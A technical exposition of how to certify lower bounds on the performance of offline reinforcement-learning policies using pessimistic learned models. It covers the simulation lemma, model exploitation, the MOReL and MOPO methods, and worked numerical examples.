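# Certified lower bounds on the performance of learned policies from pessimistic models

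## What is being certified, and why a learned model alone is not enough

A certified lower bound on the performance of a learned policy is a number that the policy's true average score does not fall below, under stated assumptions and at a stated level of confidence. A policy is the decision rule produced by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from the rewards that follow them.

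Certified lower bounds on a policy's performance matter most where trying out the policy is risky. Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation*, give the examples of medicine, education and autonomous driving, where a policy may be used only if it meets a minimum standard. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, add that an accurate simulator is often unavailable too, because patients, users or students are part of the environment. The evaluator then has only a record of past decisions and whatever model can be learned from it.

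### The setting

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and transition dynamics, which give the probability of each next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed not to depend on anything earlier.

A house's heating controller can serve as an example. The state is the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the hour. The action is off, low or high. The reward at each step is minus the sum of the energy cost and a penalty for discomfort. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, here one day. The policy's performance, $J(\pi)$, is its expected return, the average over all the days that might occur.

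The horizon is the number of steps in an episode, 96 if the controller acts every quarter of an hour. Many authors instead let the process run on indefinitely and multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so that

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. Distant rewards then count for little, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as an effective horizon: 10 steps at $\gamma=0.9$, 100 steps at $\gamma=0.99$. Rothfuss and colleagues work with a fixed horizon and no discounting, Jiang and Xie mostly with the discounted form.

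The offline data is last winter's log from the old thermostat, a list of transitions that each contain a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The old thermostat is the behaviour policy. Suppose the manufacturer now has a new policy that heats the house before dawn, when electricity is cheap. The new policy's return depends on how the walls hold heat overnight, but the log has little data on this because the old thermostat hardly ever heated the house before dawn. The two policies have different occupancies, meaning that they visit different states and actions, or the same ones with different frequency.

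Importance sampling uses the log without a model. It weights each recorded episode by how much more probable its actions are under the new policy than under the behaviour policy that produced the log. Jiang and Xie illustrate its weakness with a problem that has one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy picks at random. A policy that always takes the first action matches only about one in a million recorded 20-step episodes, although a modest log would contain enough information to evaluate it. The method also requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which are unknown if the data come from human experts. A learned model of the dynamics uses every transition separately and avoids both difficulties, but it introduces its own prediction errors.

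### The task

Rothfuss and colleagues call the task conservative off-policy evaluation, "off-policy" because the data come from a policy other than the one under evaluation. Its inputs are the offline data, a policy $\pi_e$ and a confidence level $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The task is to find the largest number $b$ such that

$$b \le J(\pi_e) \quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta .$$

The probability is over the data, so if one collected a fresh log many times and computed $b$ from each, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the results would exceed the true performance. Because $J$ is an average over episodes, a heating policy that meets its bound may still leave the house freezing on some nights. Where that is unacceptable, Rothfuss and colleagues suggest writing each safety requirement as a separate quantity whose expected value must not be negative, and bounding it in the same way.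 The chances of error can then add up, so ten requirements at $\delta=0.01$ each guarantee only 90% confidence in all of them together.

A bound is valid if it lies at or below the true performance with the stated confidence, and tight if it is close to it. Suppose the heating policy's daily return can lie between −20 and 0 euros and its true average is −6. A bound of −7 is then correct and tight, −15 is correct but loose, and −5 is wrong. A bound of −20 is vacuous, because it is correct for every policy and needs no data. The word "largest" in the definition excludes a vacuous bound when the data allow a better one.

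Validity and tightness trade off, since a smaller $\delta$ generally means a lower $b$. In one method that Jiang and Xie analyse, validity also requires weaker assumptions than tightness does. A loose bound can keep a good policy out of use or lead someone to collect more data, while an invalid bound can lead someone to deploy a bad policy.

### Running the policy in a best-guess model

The obvious way to evaluate a policy with a learned model, averaging its returns over many simulated runs, can give the wrong answer. A toy problem that Rothfuss and colleagues call PointSafety shows how. A point in a plane starts at (−2, 0) and has to reach (2, 0), and each action shifts it by at most 0.5 in either coordinate. A danger zone with strongly negative rewards, a circle of radius 1 around the origin, lies between the start and the goal. Each policy in the example steers straight to an intermediate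 point (0, $y$) and then straight to the goal. At $y=1.1$ the intermediate point is above the circle, but the sloping path to it still passes through the circle. The path just touches the circle at $y=2/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.155.

The offline data come from the policy with $y=1.6$, with small random disturbances added to its actions. Without the disturbances, that policy's path stays about 0.25 away from the circular danger zone. The policy under evaluation has $y=1.1$ and enters the zone by less than 0.04. Rothfuss and colleagues ran it in a neutral model, which uses the average prediction of a learned neural-network model as the next state. The predicted path stayed outside the zone, so the unsafe policy was wrongly judged safe. Their own method, in which an adversary picks the worst next state within the model's error margins, predicted a path that enters the zone.

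This can happen even when the model is fairly accurate. Here the true dynamics are simple addition, and the position error that changes the verdict is less than a tenth of the largest shift in one coordinate. A best guess may be too high, as it was here, or too low, and the direction of the error is not known in advance.

One constructed example doesn't show how common this is, but in the same work Rothfuss and colleagues also ran tests on three simulated control tasks: a pendulum, a hopping robot and a running robot. They trained policies, generated data with mediocre intermediate versions, and then usually evaluated one of the best versions. This is similar to the situation of a developer whose newest policy is better than the ones that produced the logged data. The researchers tried several neutral ways of drawing predictions from the learned model, and the predictions often overestimated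 the true return, especially for the hopping robot.

### Model exploitation

In PointSafety, the policy existed before anyone used the model. The problem gets worse when the model is also used to train the policy. An optimiser that searches for high predicted return will find good policies, but it will also find policies whose return the model overestimates, and the predicted return alone is not enough to tell them apart. Researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a policy using transitions that the model misestimates to reach artificially high returns that do not transfer to the true environment.

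The best-known case comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They then trained a policy entirely inside the imitation. In early runs the policy found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all, and when a fireball did begin to form, certain movements made it vanish. The real game has no such loophole. Ha and Schmidhuber could make the imitation more random by raising a parameter called the temperature, and they measured each resulting policy in both places:

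| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that acts at random scores 210 in the real game. At the lowest temperature, a policy with a nearly perfect predicted score did slightly worse than that in the real game. At 1.15, the model's score is below the real one, as a lower bound should be. It is still not a certificate, because the method does not fix the temperature in advance, and we can tell that 1.15 was high enough and 1.00 was not only from scores in the real game. The scores also vary widely between episodes.

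*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies, by return, in the opposite order from the environment. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the set of policies contains all small variations of some policy. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as the environment does, and cases where every policy has the same return. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies does not prevent this.

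However, a bound on the model's error limits the size of the reversals. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model's next-state probabilities are off by at most 0.01 in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. The paper's formula then implies that, at $\gamma=0.9$, one policy cannot lead another by more than about 0.8 in one world and trail it by more than that in the other, out of a maximum return of 10. At $\gamma=0.99$ the limit is about 50 out of 100, which is too loose to be much help.

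A model can rank policies wrongly and still give valid certificates. A pessimistic model will often rank a good but unfamiliar policy below a mediocre familiar one, because it predicts lower returns for whatever the data do not support. This is a reversal in the paper's sense, and the theorem shows that some reversals are unavoidable. Each policy's predicted return can still lie below its true return, which is all that validity requires.

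The severity of exploitation varies in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026), a method that plans a few steps ahead and replans at every step, showed only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one simulated task, probably because the short plans left errors little room to grow. Overestimates can also have other causes. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), all planners overestimated returns by about 2, rising to around 2.5 for longer plans. Gradient-based and sampling-based planners were off by nearly the same amount, and the paper attributes the overestimates to a value estimate deliberately fitted to the more favourable outcomes, so changing only the optimiser would have left most of the gap.

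### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

A lower bound on one policy's return, $b\le J(\pi_e)$, is a statement about an absolute level. Much of the theory of offline reinforcement learning concerns something else, a bound on how far a learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of a competitor:

$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}})-J(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $\pi_{\text{cp}}$ may be the best policy of all or the best one that the data cover. Jiang and Xie prove several results of this form. A small $\varepsilon$ does not make the policy good enough to use. If the best possible heating policy averages −15 euros a day, a policy within 1 euro of it may average −16, and a required level of −8 is out of reach for both.

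Safe policy improvement is a guarantee relative to a baseline, usually the behaviour policy. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) requires the new policy to match or exceed the baseline's performance, up to an admissible loss $\zeta$, so that $J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge J(\pi_{\text{base}})-\zeta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this can require substantial data. A practical alternative is to depart from the baseline only where the log holds enough examples of a state and action.

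It can be easier to certify that a new policy improves on a reference policy than to certify how well the new policy performs. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two policies within each version of the world that the data leave possible, and defines the certified improvement as the smallest difference. Unknowns that affect both policies alike then cancel. For example, if we don't know how fast a house loses heat, the daily cost of either policy may be uncertain by several euros, but the difference between their costs is uncertain by less.

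A guaranteed improvement over a baseline gives a lower bound on the policy's return if we also have a lower bound on the baseline's return, which the baseline's own recorded episodes can often provide. A bound on the policy's shortfall relative to a competitor gives a lower bound on its return only if we already have one for the competitor. The decision to deploy usually depends on whether the policy meets a fixed standard, so the relevant guarantee is a lower bound on the policy's own return.

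### The parts of a certificate

Building such a bound from a model takes five parts, in this order:

1. Data: the recorded transitions, together with assumptions about their origin, for instance that they come from the same environment in which the policy will run.
2. An error bound: a limit, derived from the data, on how far the model's predictions can lie from the true dynamics. Rothfuss and colleagues require it to hold for all states and actions at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, and call a model with this property calibrated.
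3. A pessimistic model: the learned model, altered by means of the error bound so that the return it predicts cannot exceed the true one as long as the error bound holds.
4. Evaluation of the policy in that model. An average over a limited number of simulated episodes has a sampling error of its own, and Zhu and colleagues subtract a separate term for estimation error in their certificates of improvement.
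5. A decision: comparing $b$ with the required level. If $b$ reaches it, the certificate supports deployment, with a correction if the same bound also served to pick the policy from among several. If $b$ falls short, the policy may still be a good one whose true return lies well above $b$, and the next step is to collect data where the policy would go or to keep the old policy running.

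## How errors in predicted transitions become errors in predicted return

The simulation lemma connects a certificate's bound on single-step error to its bound on the return of a whole episode. The lemma goes back to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002 on how a program should explore an unknown environment. According to *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), it is often a key step in proofs about evaluating policies from offline data.

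### The derivation

Let $P$ be the true transition dynamics and $\hat P$ the model's. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true performance of policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ its performance in the model. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ in the real environment, and $\hat V^\pi(s)$ is the same quantity in the model. Suppose for now that the evaluator knows the rewards, so only the transitions can be wrong.

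Suppose the heating policy runs in the model for the first $j$ steps and in the real house after that, and $W_j$ is the expected return of this mixed run. Then $W_0$ is the true return $J(\pi)$, and $W_j$ approaches the predicted return $\hat J(\pi)$ as $j$ grows. The predicted return minus the true return is the sum of the changes $W_{j+1}-W_j$ over all $j$, because the intermediate terms cancel, which is why the argument is called telescoping.

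Each small change comes from a single transition. The runs behind $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ are alike for the first $j$ steps and arrive at the same distribution of state and action. The real house then produces the next state in one run, and the model produces it in the other. Afterwards both continue in the real house, where the expected remaining return is $V^\pi$. Adding up the changes gives

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\hat d_t}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}V^\pi(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}V^\pi(s')\Big],$$

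where $\hat d_t$ is the distribution of state and action at step $t$ in the model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, prove the lemma in this way and build an offline reinforcement learning method on it. Call it the model-occupancy form.

One can also run the policy in the real house first and switch to the model after $j$ steps. The same argument then gives

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_t}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\hat V^\pi(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\hat V^\pi(s')\Big],$$

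with $d_t$ the distribution at step $t$ in the real environment. This true-occupancy form is the one that Zhu and colleagues prove, for a fixed horizon and without discounting. If the model's rewards are wrong too, the difference between predicted and true reward joins the bracket at every step.

Both forms are exact equalities, and they hold without the Markov assumption if "state" means everything that has happened so far. *Memphis* (2026), a case study of a simulated business task for AI agents, uses the lemma with the full record of messages, actions, payments and deliveries as the state, but it does not estimate the one-step errors, so its bound has no numerical value.

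### Which form an evaluator can compute

The evaluator can compute the value function in the true-occupancy form, $\hat V^\pi$, from the model. But this form averages over the states that the policy visits in the real environment, which are unknown before deployment. The evaluator therefore needs an error bound that holds at every state the policy might visit.

One way around this is to stay close to a policy whose visits in the real system were recorded. Suppose the model's error is known along the old thermostat's visits, and the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones by at most $\delta$ in total variation in every state. The chance that the two policies have chosen different actions grows with every step. With rewards between 0 and 1, Zhu and colleagues' formula adds at most $\delta H(H+1)(H+2)/6$ to the possible error in return. For a day of $H = 96$ steps, that is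 about 152,000 times $\delta$, which exceeds the largest possible return of 96 once $\delta$ passes 0.0006. Without further assumptions, this approach gives a useful bound only for policies that hardly differ from the old one.

The model-occupancy form averages over states that the policy visits in the model, which the evaluator can sample by running the policy there. The unknown part is now $V^\pi$, the quantity being evaluated, but bounds on it are enough. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, whatever the true dynamics are. The evaluator then needs only simulated runs, an error bound for the states and actions that occur in them, and the range of the rewards.

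The lemma doesn't count the model's errors in states the model never reaches. Suppose the real boiler can break down, but the model has no state for a broken boiler. The real house can get into that state only through a transition that the model predicted wrongly. The lemma counts this error in the state where the transition starts, while the boiler still works. The error term already allows for the worst possible future after the transition, so any further errors about the broken boiler can't add to it.

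The disadvantage of the model-occupancy form is that the evaluator usually has to assume the full range of the true value function $V^\pi$, whereas the range of $\hat V^\pi$ can be computed and may be much smaller. If the cost of the rest of the day hardly depends on the current temperature, an error in the predicted temperature adds little to the true-occupancy bound on the error in return. It adds as much to the model-occupancy bound as any other error would, unless something more is known about $V^\pi$.

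### From one-step error to a deduction

If two distributions differ by $\varepsilon$ in total variation, the averages of any function $f$ under them differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the range of $f$, its largest value minus its smallest. This is because moving a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability turns one distribution into the other, and each unit of probability moved changes the average by at most the range.

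Apply this to a horizon of $H$ steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. After the transition at step $t$, counting from 0, there are $H-t-1$ rewards left, so the value function has a range of at most $H-t-1$. The sum over all steps is

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le\varepsilon\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t-1)=\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon .$$

With discounting, the range is $1/(1-\gamma)$ at every step and the discount factors add up to another $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the limit is

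$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Subtracting this from the predicted return gives a valid lower bound whenever the error bound holds. The deduction grows with the square of the horizon because a longer episode has more transitions that can go wrong and more reward to lose after each one. Errors in the reward function also add up over a longer episode, but they don't affect later rewards. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that they are therefore much less severe. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 at every step adds at most 1 to the error in predicted return, while a transition error of 0.01 can add 99.

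The deduction grows quadratically partly because the largest possible return also grows with the horizon. As a fraction of that maximum, the deduction is $(H-1)\varepsilon/2$. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) treats the case in which only the final state earns a score, between 0 and 1. The range of the value function is then 1 however many steps remain, and the transition errors change the predicted return by at most $H\varepsilon$, or 1 if that is smaller. This bound is linear in the horizon, but as a fraction of the maximum return it is no better than before. Whether a bound is useful depends roughly on the number of steps times the error per step.

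The deduction needed for a valid certificate depends on how total variation distance is scaled. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the value function has a range of $2R/(1-\gamma)$, and the deduction is $2\gamma R\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) use this expression in *MOReL*. Yu and colleagues omit the 2 from the coefficient. That is correct for a distance that compares averages of functions between −1 and 1 and runs from 0 to 2, but their appendix equates this distance with the total variation that runs from 0 to 1. Anyone who uses the 0-to-1 distance in their formula deducts half the required amount.

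### What the deduction comes to in numbers

With rewards between −1 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and an error of 0.01, the return lies between −100 and 100, and the deduction is $2\times0.99\times0.01/0.01^2=198$. A policy with a perfect predicted return of 100 therefore gets a certified return of −98. If the predicted return is below 98, the bound is vacuous because it falls below the minimum possible return. Reducing the deduction to 5 requires an error of about 0.00025, so the model can misplace at most about one part in 4,000 of the probability at each step.

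A good model can still have an error of 0.01. *CyberWorld* (Masukawa, Yun and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of a computer network under attack and separates the transitions into the mechanics of the network and the attacker's strategy. Even if the mechanics are exactly right, an attacker who acts differently from the modelled one 1% of the time can shift the distribution of the next state by 0.01.

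One could suspect that the number 198 comes from careless algebra, and about half of it does. The other half is real, as an example that Lobel and Parr use shows. A machine earns a reward of 1 at every step, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the model predicts a return of 100. In reality, the machine has a 1% chance per step of failing permanently, after which it earns nothing. The model's prediction for each single step is 99% right. But the chance of still working after $t$ steps is $0.99^t$, which acts like a second discount factor, and the true return is

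$$\frac{1}{1-0.99\times0.99}\approx 50.3 .$$

An evaluator who knows only that the error is at most 0.01 can't tell this world from one in which the machine never fails. Any valid deduction must therefore be at least 49.7. Lobel and Parr prove that this is also enough: for rewards between 0 and 1, no pair of environments with this error can differ by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

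The standard lemma deducts 99 in the same case. It is looser because it adds up the misplaced probability from every step, as though the same probability could be misplaced more than once. After 200 steps with an error of 0.01 each, the total reaches 200%. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions. At least 99% of the overlap remains after each step, so at least 13% remains after 200 steps.

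For rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the two deductions compare as follows:

| Error per step (total variation) | Standard deduction | Smallest valid deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| 0.00025 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 18.0 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 99.5 |
| 0.1 | 1,980 | 181.7 |

The sharper formula never exceeds the full range of 200, but it reduces the deduction substantially only where the certificate is of little use. For a deduction of 5, it allows an error of 0.00026 instead of 0.00025. The results are similar for a fixed horizon. Zhu and colleagues construct a chain of states with the same kind of permanent failure. With 96 steps and an error of 0.01, the true discrepancy in this chain is about 34, while the standard formula gives 45.6. The two figures converge as the error shrinks.

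*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result and concludes that improvements have to come from how the model is trained rather than from a tighter analysis. This is right for an evaluator who knows only one worst-case error, but an evaluator who knows how the error limit varies between states can deduct less. Suppose the limit is 0.01 on 2% of the steps that the policy takes in the model, and 0.0001 on the rest. The average is then about 0.0003, and the model-occupancy form deducts 5.9 instead of 198. Yu and colleagues' method applies such a state-by-state limit as a penalty on the reward inside the model.

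The bounds are also loose because they ignore cancellation between errors. In the exact lemma, a transition that the model predicts too favourably can cancel one that it predicts too unfavourably. The bounds treat every error as an overestimate because the error limit constrains only the size of an error, not its sign.

### Smooth systems

Total variation is a poor measure for systems whose next state is nearly certain. If the house will be at exactly 20.00 degrees in 15 minutes and the model predicts exactly 20.01, the two distributions share no outcomes. Their total variation is therefore 1, and the deduction is the full range of the return.

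The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, which is 0.01 degrees here. If the value function has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that shifting its input by a distance $x$ changes its output by at most $Lx$, then $L$ times the Wasserstein distance can replace the range times the total variation in both forms of the lemma. Suppose each degree of difference changes the cost of the rest of the day by at most 2 euros. An error of 0.01 degrees then costs at most 0.02 euros per step, or 1.90 euros over the 95 transitions of the day that affect the return. That deduction is small enough to be usable on a scale from −20 to 0 euros.

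Everything now depends on the Lipschitz constant of the value function. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) established that the smoothness of the model governs how its errors grow over many steps. For the best possible policy, *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) gives the constant as

$$L_V=\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_P},$$

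where $L_r$ is the Lipschitz constant of the reward and $L_P$ that of the dynamics, and $\gamma L_P$ must be below 1. With $L_r=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a system in which differences shrink by a tenth per step ($L_P=0.9$) has a constant of about 9. If differences persist unchanged, it is 100. If they grow by 1% per step, it is 10,000, and at 2% the formula gives no bound at all.

For other policies, the effect on return also depends on the policy's smoothness, because a small error in the state leads to a different action. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound for deterministic systems under the condition $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)<1$, where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. This condition can be much too strict. For example, if the next state is the state plus the action, and the policy always corrects half of the deviation from zero, any error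 in the state halves at every step. But $L_f=1$ and $L_\pi=0.5$, so for $\gamma$ close to 1 the product is almost 1.5 and the condition fails. A stronger reaction by the policy always increases the product, even when the reaction reduces errors, as it does here.

Yu and colleagues consider the smoothness of the true value function generally impossible to verify in offline problems, and they prefer total variation unless something is known about the system beforehand. The true-occupancy form requires smoothness only of $\hat V^\pi$, which the evaluator can examine, but it again depends on the policy's visits in the real environment, which are unknown. The Wasserstein version is most helpful for physical systems where disturbances die out and the reward changes gradually. It fails if the reward drops abruptly at the edge of a danger zone, as it may in a problem like PointSafety, because no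 finite Lipschitz constant exists.

### Accurate predictions do not certify a decision

Zhu and colleagues use two small constructions to show that the size of the transition error alone does not determine whether a decision based on the model is right.

In one example, an agent chooses between two actions and gets a reward if it succeeds. The true chances of success are 50% for action A and 49.5% for action B, but the model predicts 50% for A and 50.5% for B. Its error is only 0.01 in total variation, yet it ranks the actions in the wrong order. An arbitrarily small error can do the same if the true chances are close enough together. Choosing B then loses little, here half a percent of the reward, but a claim that B improves on A is still false. Whether an error matters depends on its size relative to the difference between the actions' chances of success. An error of 0.01 could not reverse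 the ranking of A and a third action with a 75% chance of success.

In the other construction, the next state has two components, and the reward depends on only one of them. The model predicts that component perfectly and always gets the other wrong. For example, a model of the house might get every temperature right but always predict that the hall light is on when it is off. The total variation is 1, the maximum, but the predicted return of every policy is exact. A bound based on total variation is vacuous here, so a vacuous bound is not evidence that the model is unfit for its purpose.

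Errors that affect two policies alike cancel in rankings, just as they do in certificates of improvement. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, show this by subtracting the true-occupancy form for one policy from that for another. They tested it with 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure. On the walking task, the best policy had a true return of 171, while the model predicted no more than 136.5 for any policy. The model's ranking still agreed well with the true one. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.80 on the walking task and 0.96 on the cheetah task.

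Such cancellation does not help when bounding one policy's return. If a model understates or overstates every reward by 0.1, it still ranks policies perfectly, but at $\gamma=0.99$ every predicted return is too low or too high by 10. If the returns are too high, a lower bound has to subtract the full 10.

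## Models that stop or charge a penalty where predictions are unreliable

Subtracting a single amount for the model's worst error anywhere lowers the certified return of every policy equally, including policies that never leave familiar situations. Building the pessimism into the model instead lowers a policy's return only when the policy goes where the predictions are unreliable.

Two methods that appeared at the same time in 2020 penalize a policy for reaching steps where the model's predictions are unreliable. MOReL, from Kidambi and colleagues, ends the simulated run at the first unreliable step and assigns the lowest reward from then on. MOPO, from Yu and colleagues, lets the run continue but subtracts a penalty from the reward at every unreliable step. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses these two as its examples of pessimism in learned models.

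### How MOReL builds its model

Kidambi and colleagues assume that rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$ and that the reward function is known. They build the pessimistic model and use it in four steps:

1. Fit a model $\hat P$ of the dynamics to the offline data.
2. Mark each pair of a state and an action as known or unknown. A pair is known if the evaluator can guarantee that the predicted distribution of the next state is within $\alpha$ of the true one in total variation. All other pairs are unknown.
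3. Add an extra state called HALT. Every unknown pair leads to HALT with certainty, whatever $\hat P$ predicts, and the run never leaves it. Each step in HALT pays $-R$, the lowest possible reward.
4. Evaluate a given policy in the altered model, or search for the policy with the highest return in it.

A pair counts as unknown if the evaluator can't guarantee that the model's prediction is accurate there, even if it is. For example, a model of the house may predict perfectly how the rooms warm up before dawn, but the pair is still unknown if the log has no examples of this and nothing else supports the prediction. More data near the pair or prior knowledge can make a guarantee possible. A model built on the physics of heat loss, for instance, may justify a guarantee for situations that never occurred in the log.

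Kearns and Singh used the division into known and unknown pairs before MOReL did, but for exploration rather than pessimism.

### MOReL's lower bound

Let $J_{\text{halt}}(\pi)$ be the policy's return in the altered model. Let $\rho_0$ be the true distribution of the first state of an episode and $\hat\rho_0$ the one estimated from the data. One half of Kidambi and colleagues' Theorem 1, rearranged, is

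$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ J_{\text{halt}}(\pi)-\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0)-\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha .$$

The term with the total variation $D_{TV}$ allows for errors in the estimate of where episodes begin. If the estimate misplaces 1% of the starting probability, 1% of episodes may begin in worse states than predicted. Each of those episodes can have a return lower than predicted by at most the full range of possible returns, $2R/(1-\gamma)$. With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the range is 20, so the deduction is 1% of 20, or 0.2.

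The term with $\alpha$ is the usual amount subtracted under the simulation lemma, but $\alpha$ now limits the error only at known pairs. With the same numbers, $\alpha=0.01$ lowers the bound by 1.8.

Unknown pairs need no deduction, because the altered model already replaces everything after them with the worst possible outcome. At known pairs, the model is still an ordinary best guess and can be too optimistic, so the return in the altered model is only what Kidambi and colleagues call an approximate lower bound. To get a certified bound, the evaluator still has to subtract the two terms. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the deduction but makes more pairs unknown, which lowers $J_{\text{halt}}$.

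The other half of the theorem limits how far the altered model can underestimate a policy, depending on how soon the policy reaches an unknown state-action pair. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that poor coverage hurts every offline method in the worst case, but neither result affects whether the lower bound is valid.

### Why MOReL's bound holds

The proof uses an imaginary environment between the real one and the model. This environment has the true dynamics at every known state-action pair and moves to HALT from every unknown pair.

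If the policy runs in the real and imaginary environments with the same random outcomes, the two runs are identical until the policy first reaches an unknown pair and collects its reward. From then on, the imaginary run earns $-R$ at every step, and the real run can't earn less. The return in the imaginary environment is therefore at most the true return. This holds whatever really happens after an unknown pair, as long as $-R$ is correctly set to the lowest possible reward.

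The imaginary environment and the altered model differ only at known pairs, by at most $\alpha$, and in where episodes begin. Leaving the start aside, one can match the random outcomes of the two runs so that they separate with probability at most $\alpha$ at each step. The chance that they have separated by step $t$ is then at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. After that, their rewards differ by at most $2R$ per step, so the two returns differ by at most

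$$2R\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(1-(1-\alpha)^t\big)\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha .$$

Adding the allowance for the start gives the theorem.

Kidambi and colleagues replace the sum on the left with the simpler expression on the right, but an evaluator can keep the sum. It is worth keeping because it equals the smallest valid deduction, which Lobel and Parr established four years later.

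### How MOPO charges for errors

MOPO leaves the transitions of the learned model alone and changes only the rewards. It needs an admissible error estimator, a function $u(s,a)$ that is at least as large as the model's error at every state and action. It also needs a constant $c$ that converts this error into lost return. If $u$ is in total variation, $c$ is the range of the true value function, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards between 0 and 1. The penalised reward is

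$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),\qquad \lambda=\gamma c .$$

The proof starts from the model-occupancy form of the simulation lemma. Let $G(s,a)$ be the term in brackets there, which is how much the model overestimates the future after one transition. With $\hat d_t$ again the distribution of state and action at step $t$ in the model,

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi)&=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d_t}\big[r-\gamma G\big]\\
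&\ge\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d_t}\big[r-\gamma |G|\big]\\
&\ge\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d_t}\big[r-\gamma c\,D_{TV}(\hat P,P)\big]\\
&\ge\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d_t}\big[r-\lambda u\big]=J_{\text{pen}}(\pi).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is exact. The second treats every error as an overestimate, even where the model underestimates performance. The third assumes that the misplaced probability moves from the best possible future to the worst. The fourth replaces the true error with the estimator, which may be larger. Each step can lower the result but cannot raise it.

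$J_{\text{pen}}$ is a lower bound without further deduction, provided the starting distribution is right. If the rewards come from the data, the penalty must also cover reward errors. Yu and colleagues suggest treating the reward as part of the next state, so that $u$ bounds the error in both. Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2020), in *Offline Learning for Planning*, consider a separate term for reward error unnecessary because they expect rewards and transitions to be unreliable in the same places. This assumption may be good enough for training a policy, but a certificate also needs a bound on the reward error.

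In both methods, the error guarantee concerns the model and doesn't depend on the policy. If the guarantee holds, the lower bound holds for all policies at once. This protects against model exploitation, because the bound still holds for a policy that an optimiser picked for its high return in the pessimistic model.

Yu and colleagues also derive a guarantee relative to other policies. Let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of $u$ along the runs of a policy $\pi$ in the model. The policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalised return then satisfies

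$$J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi .$$

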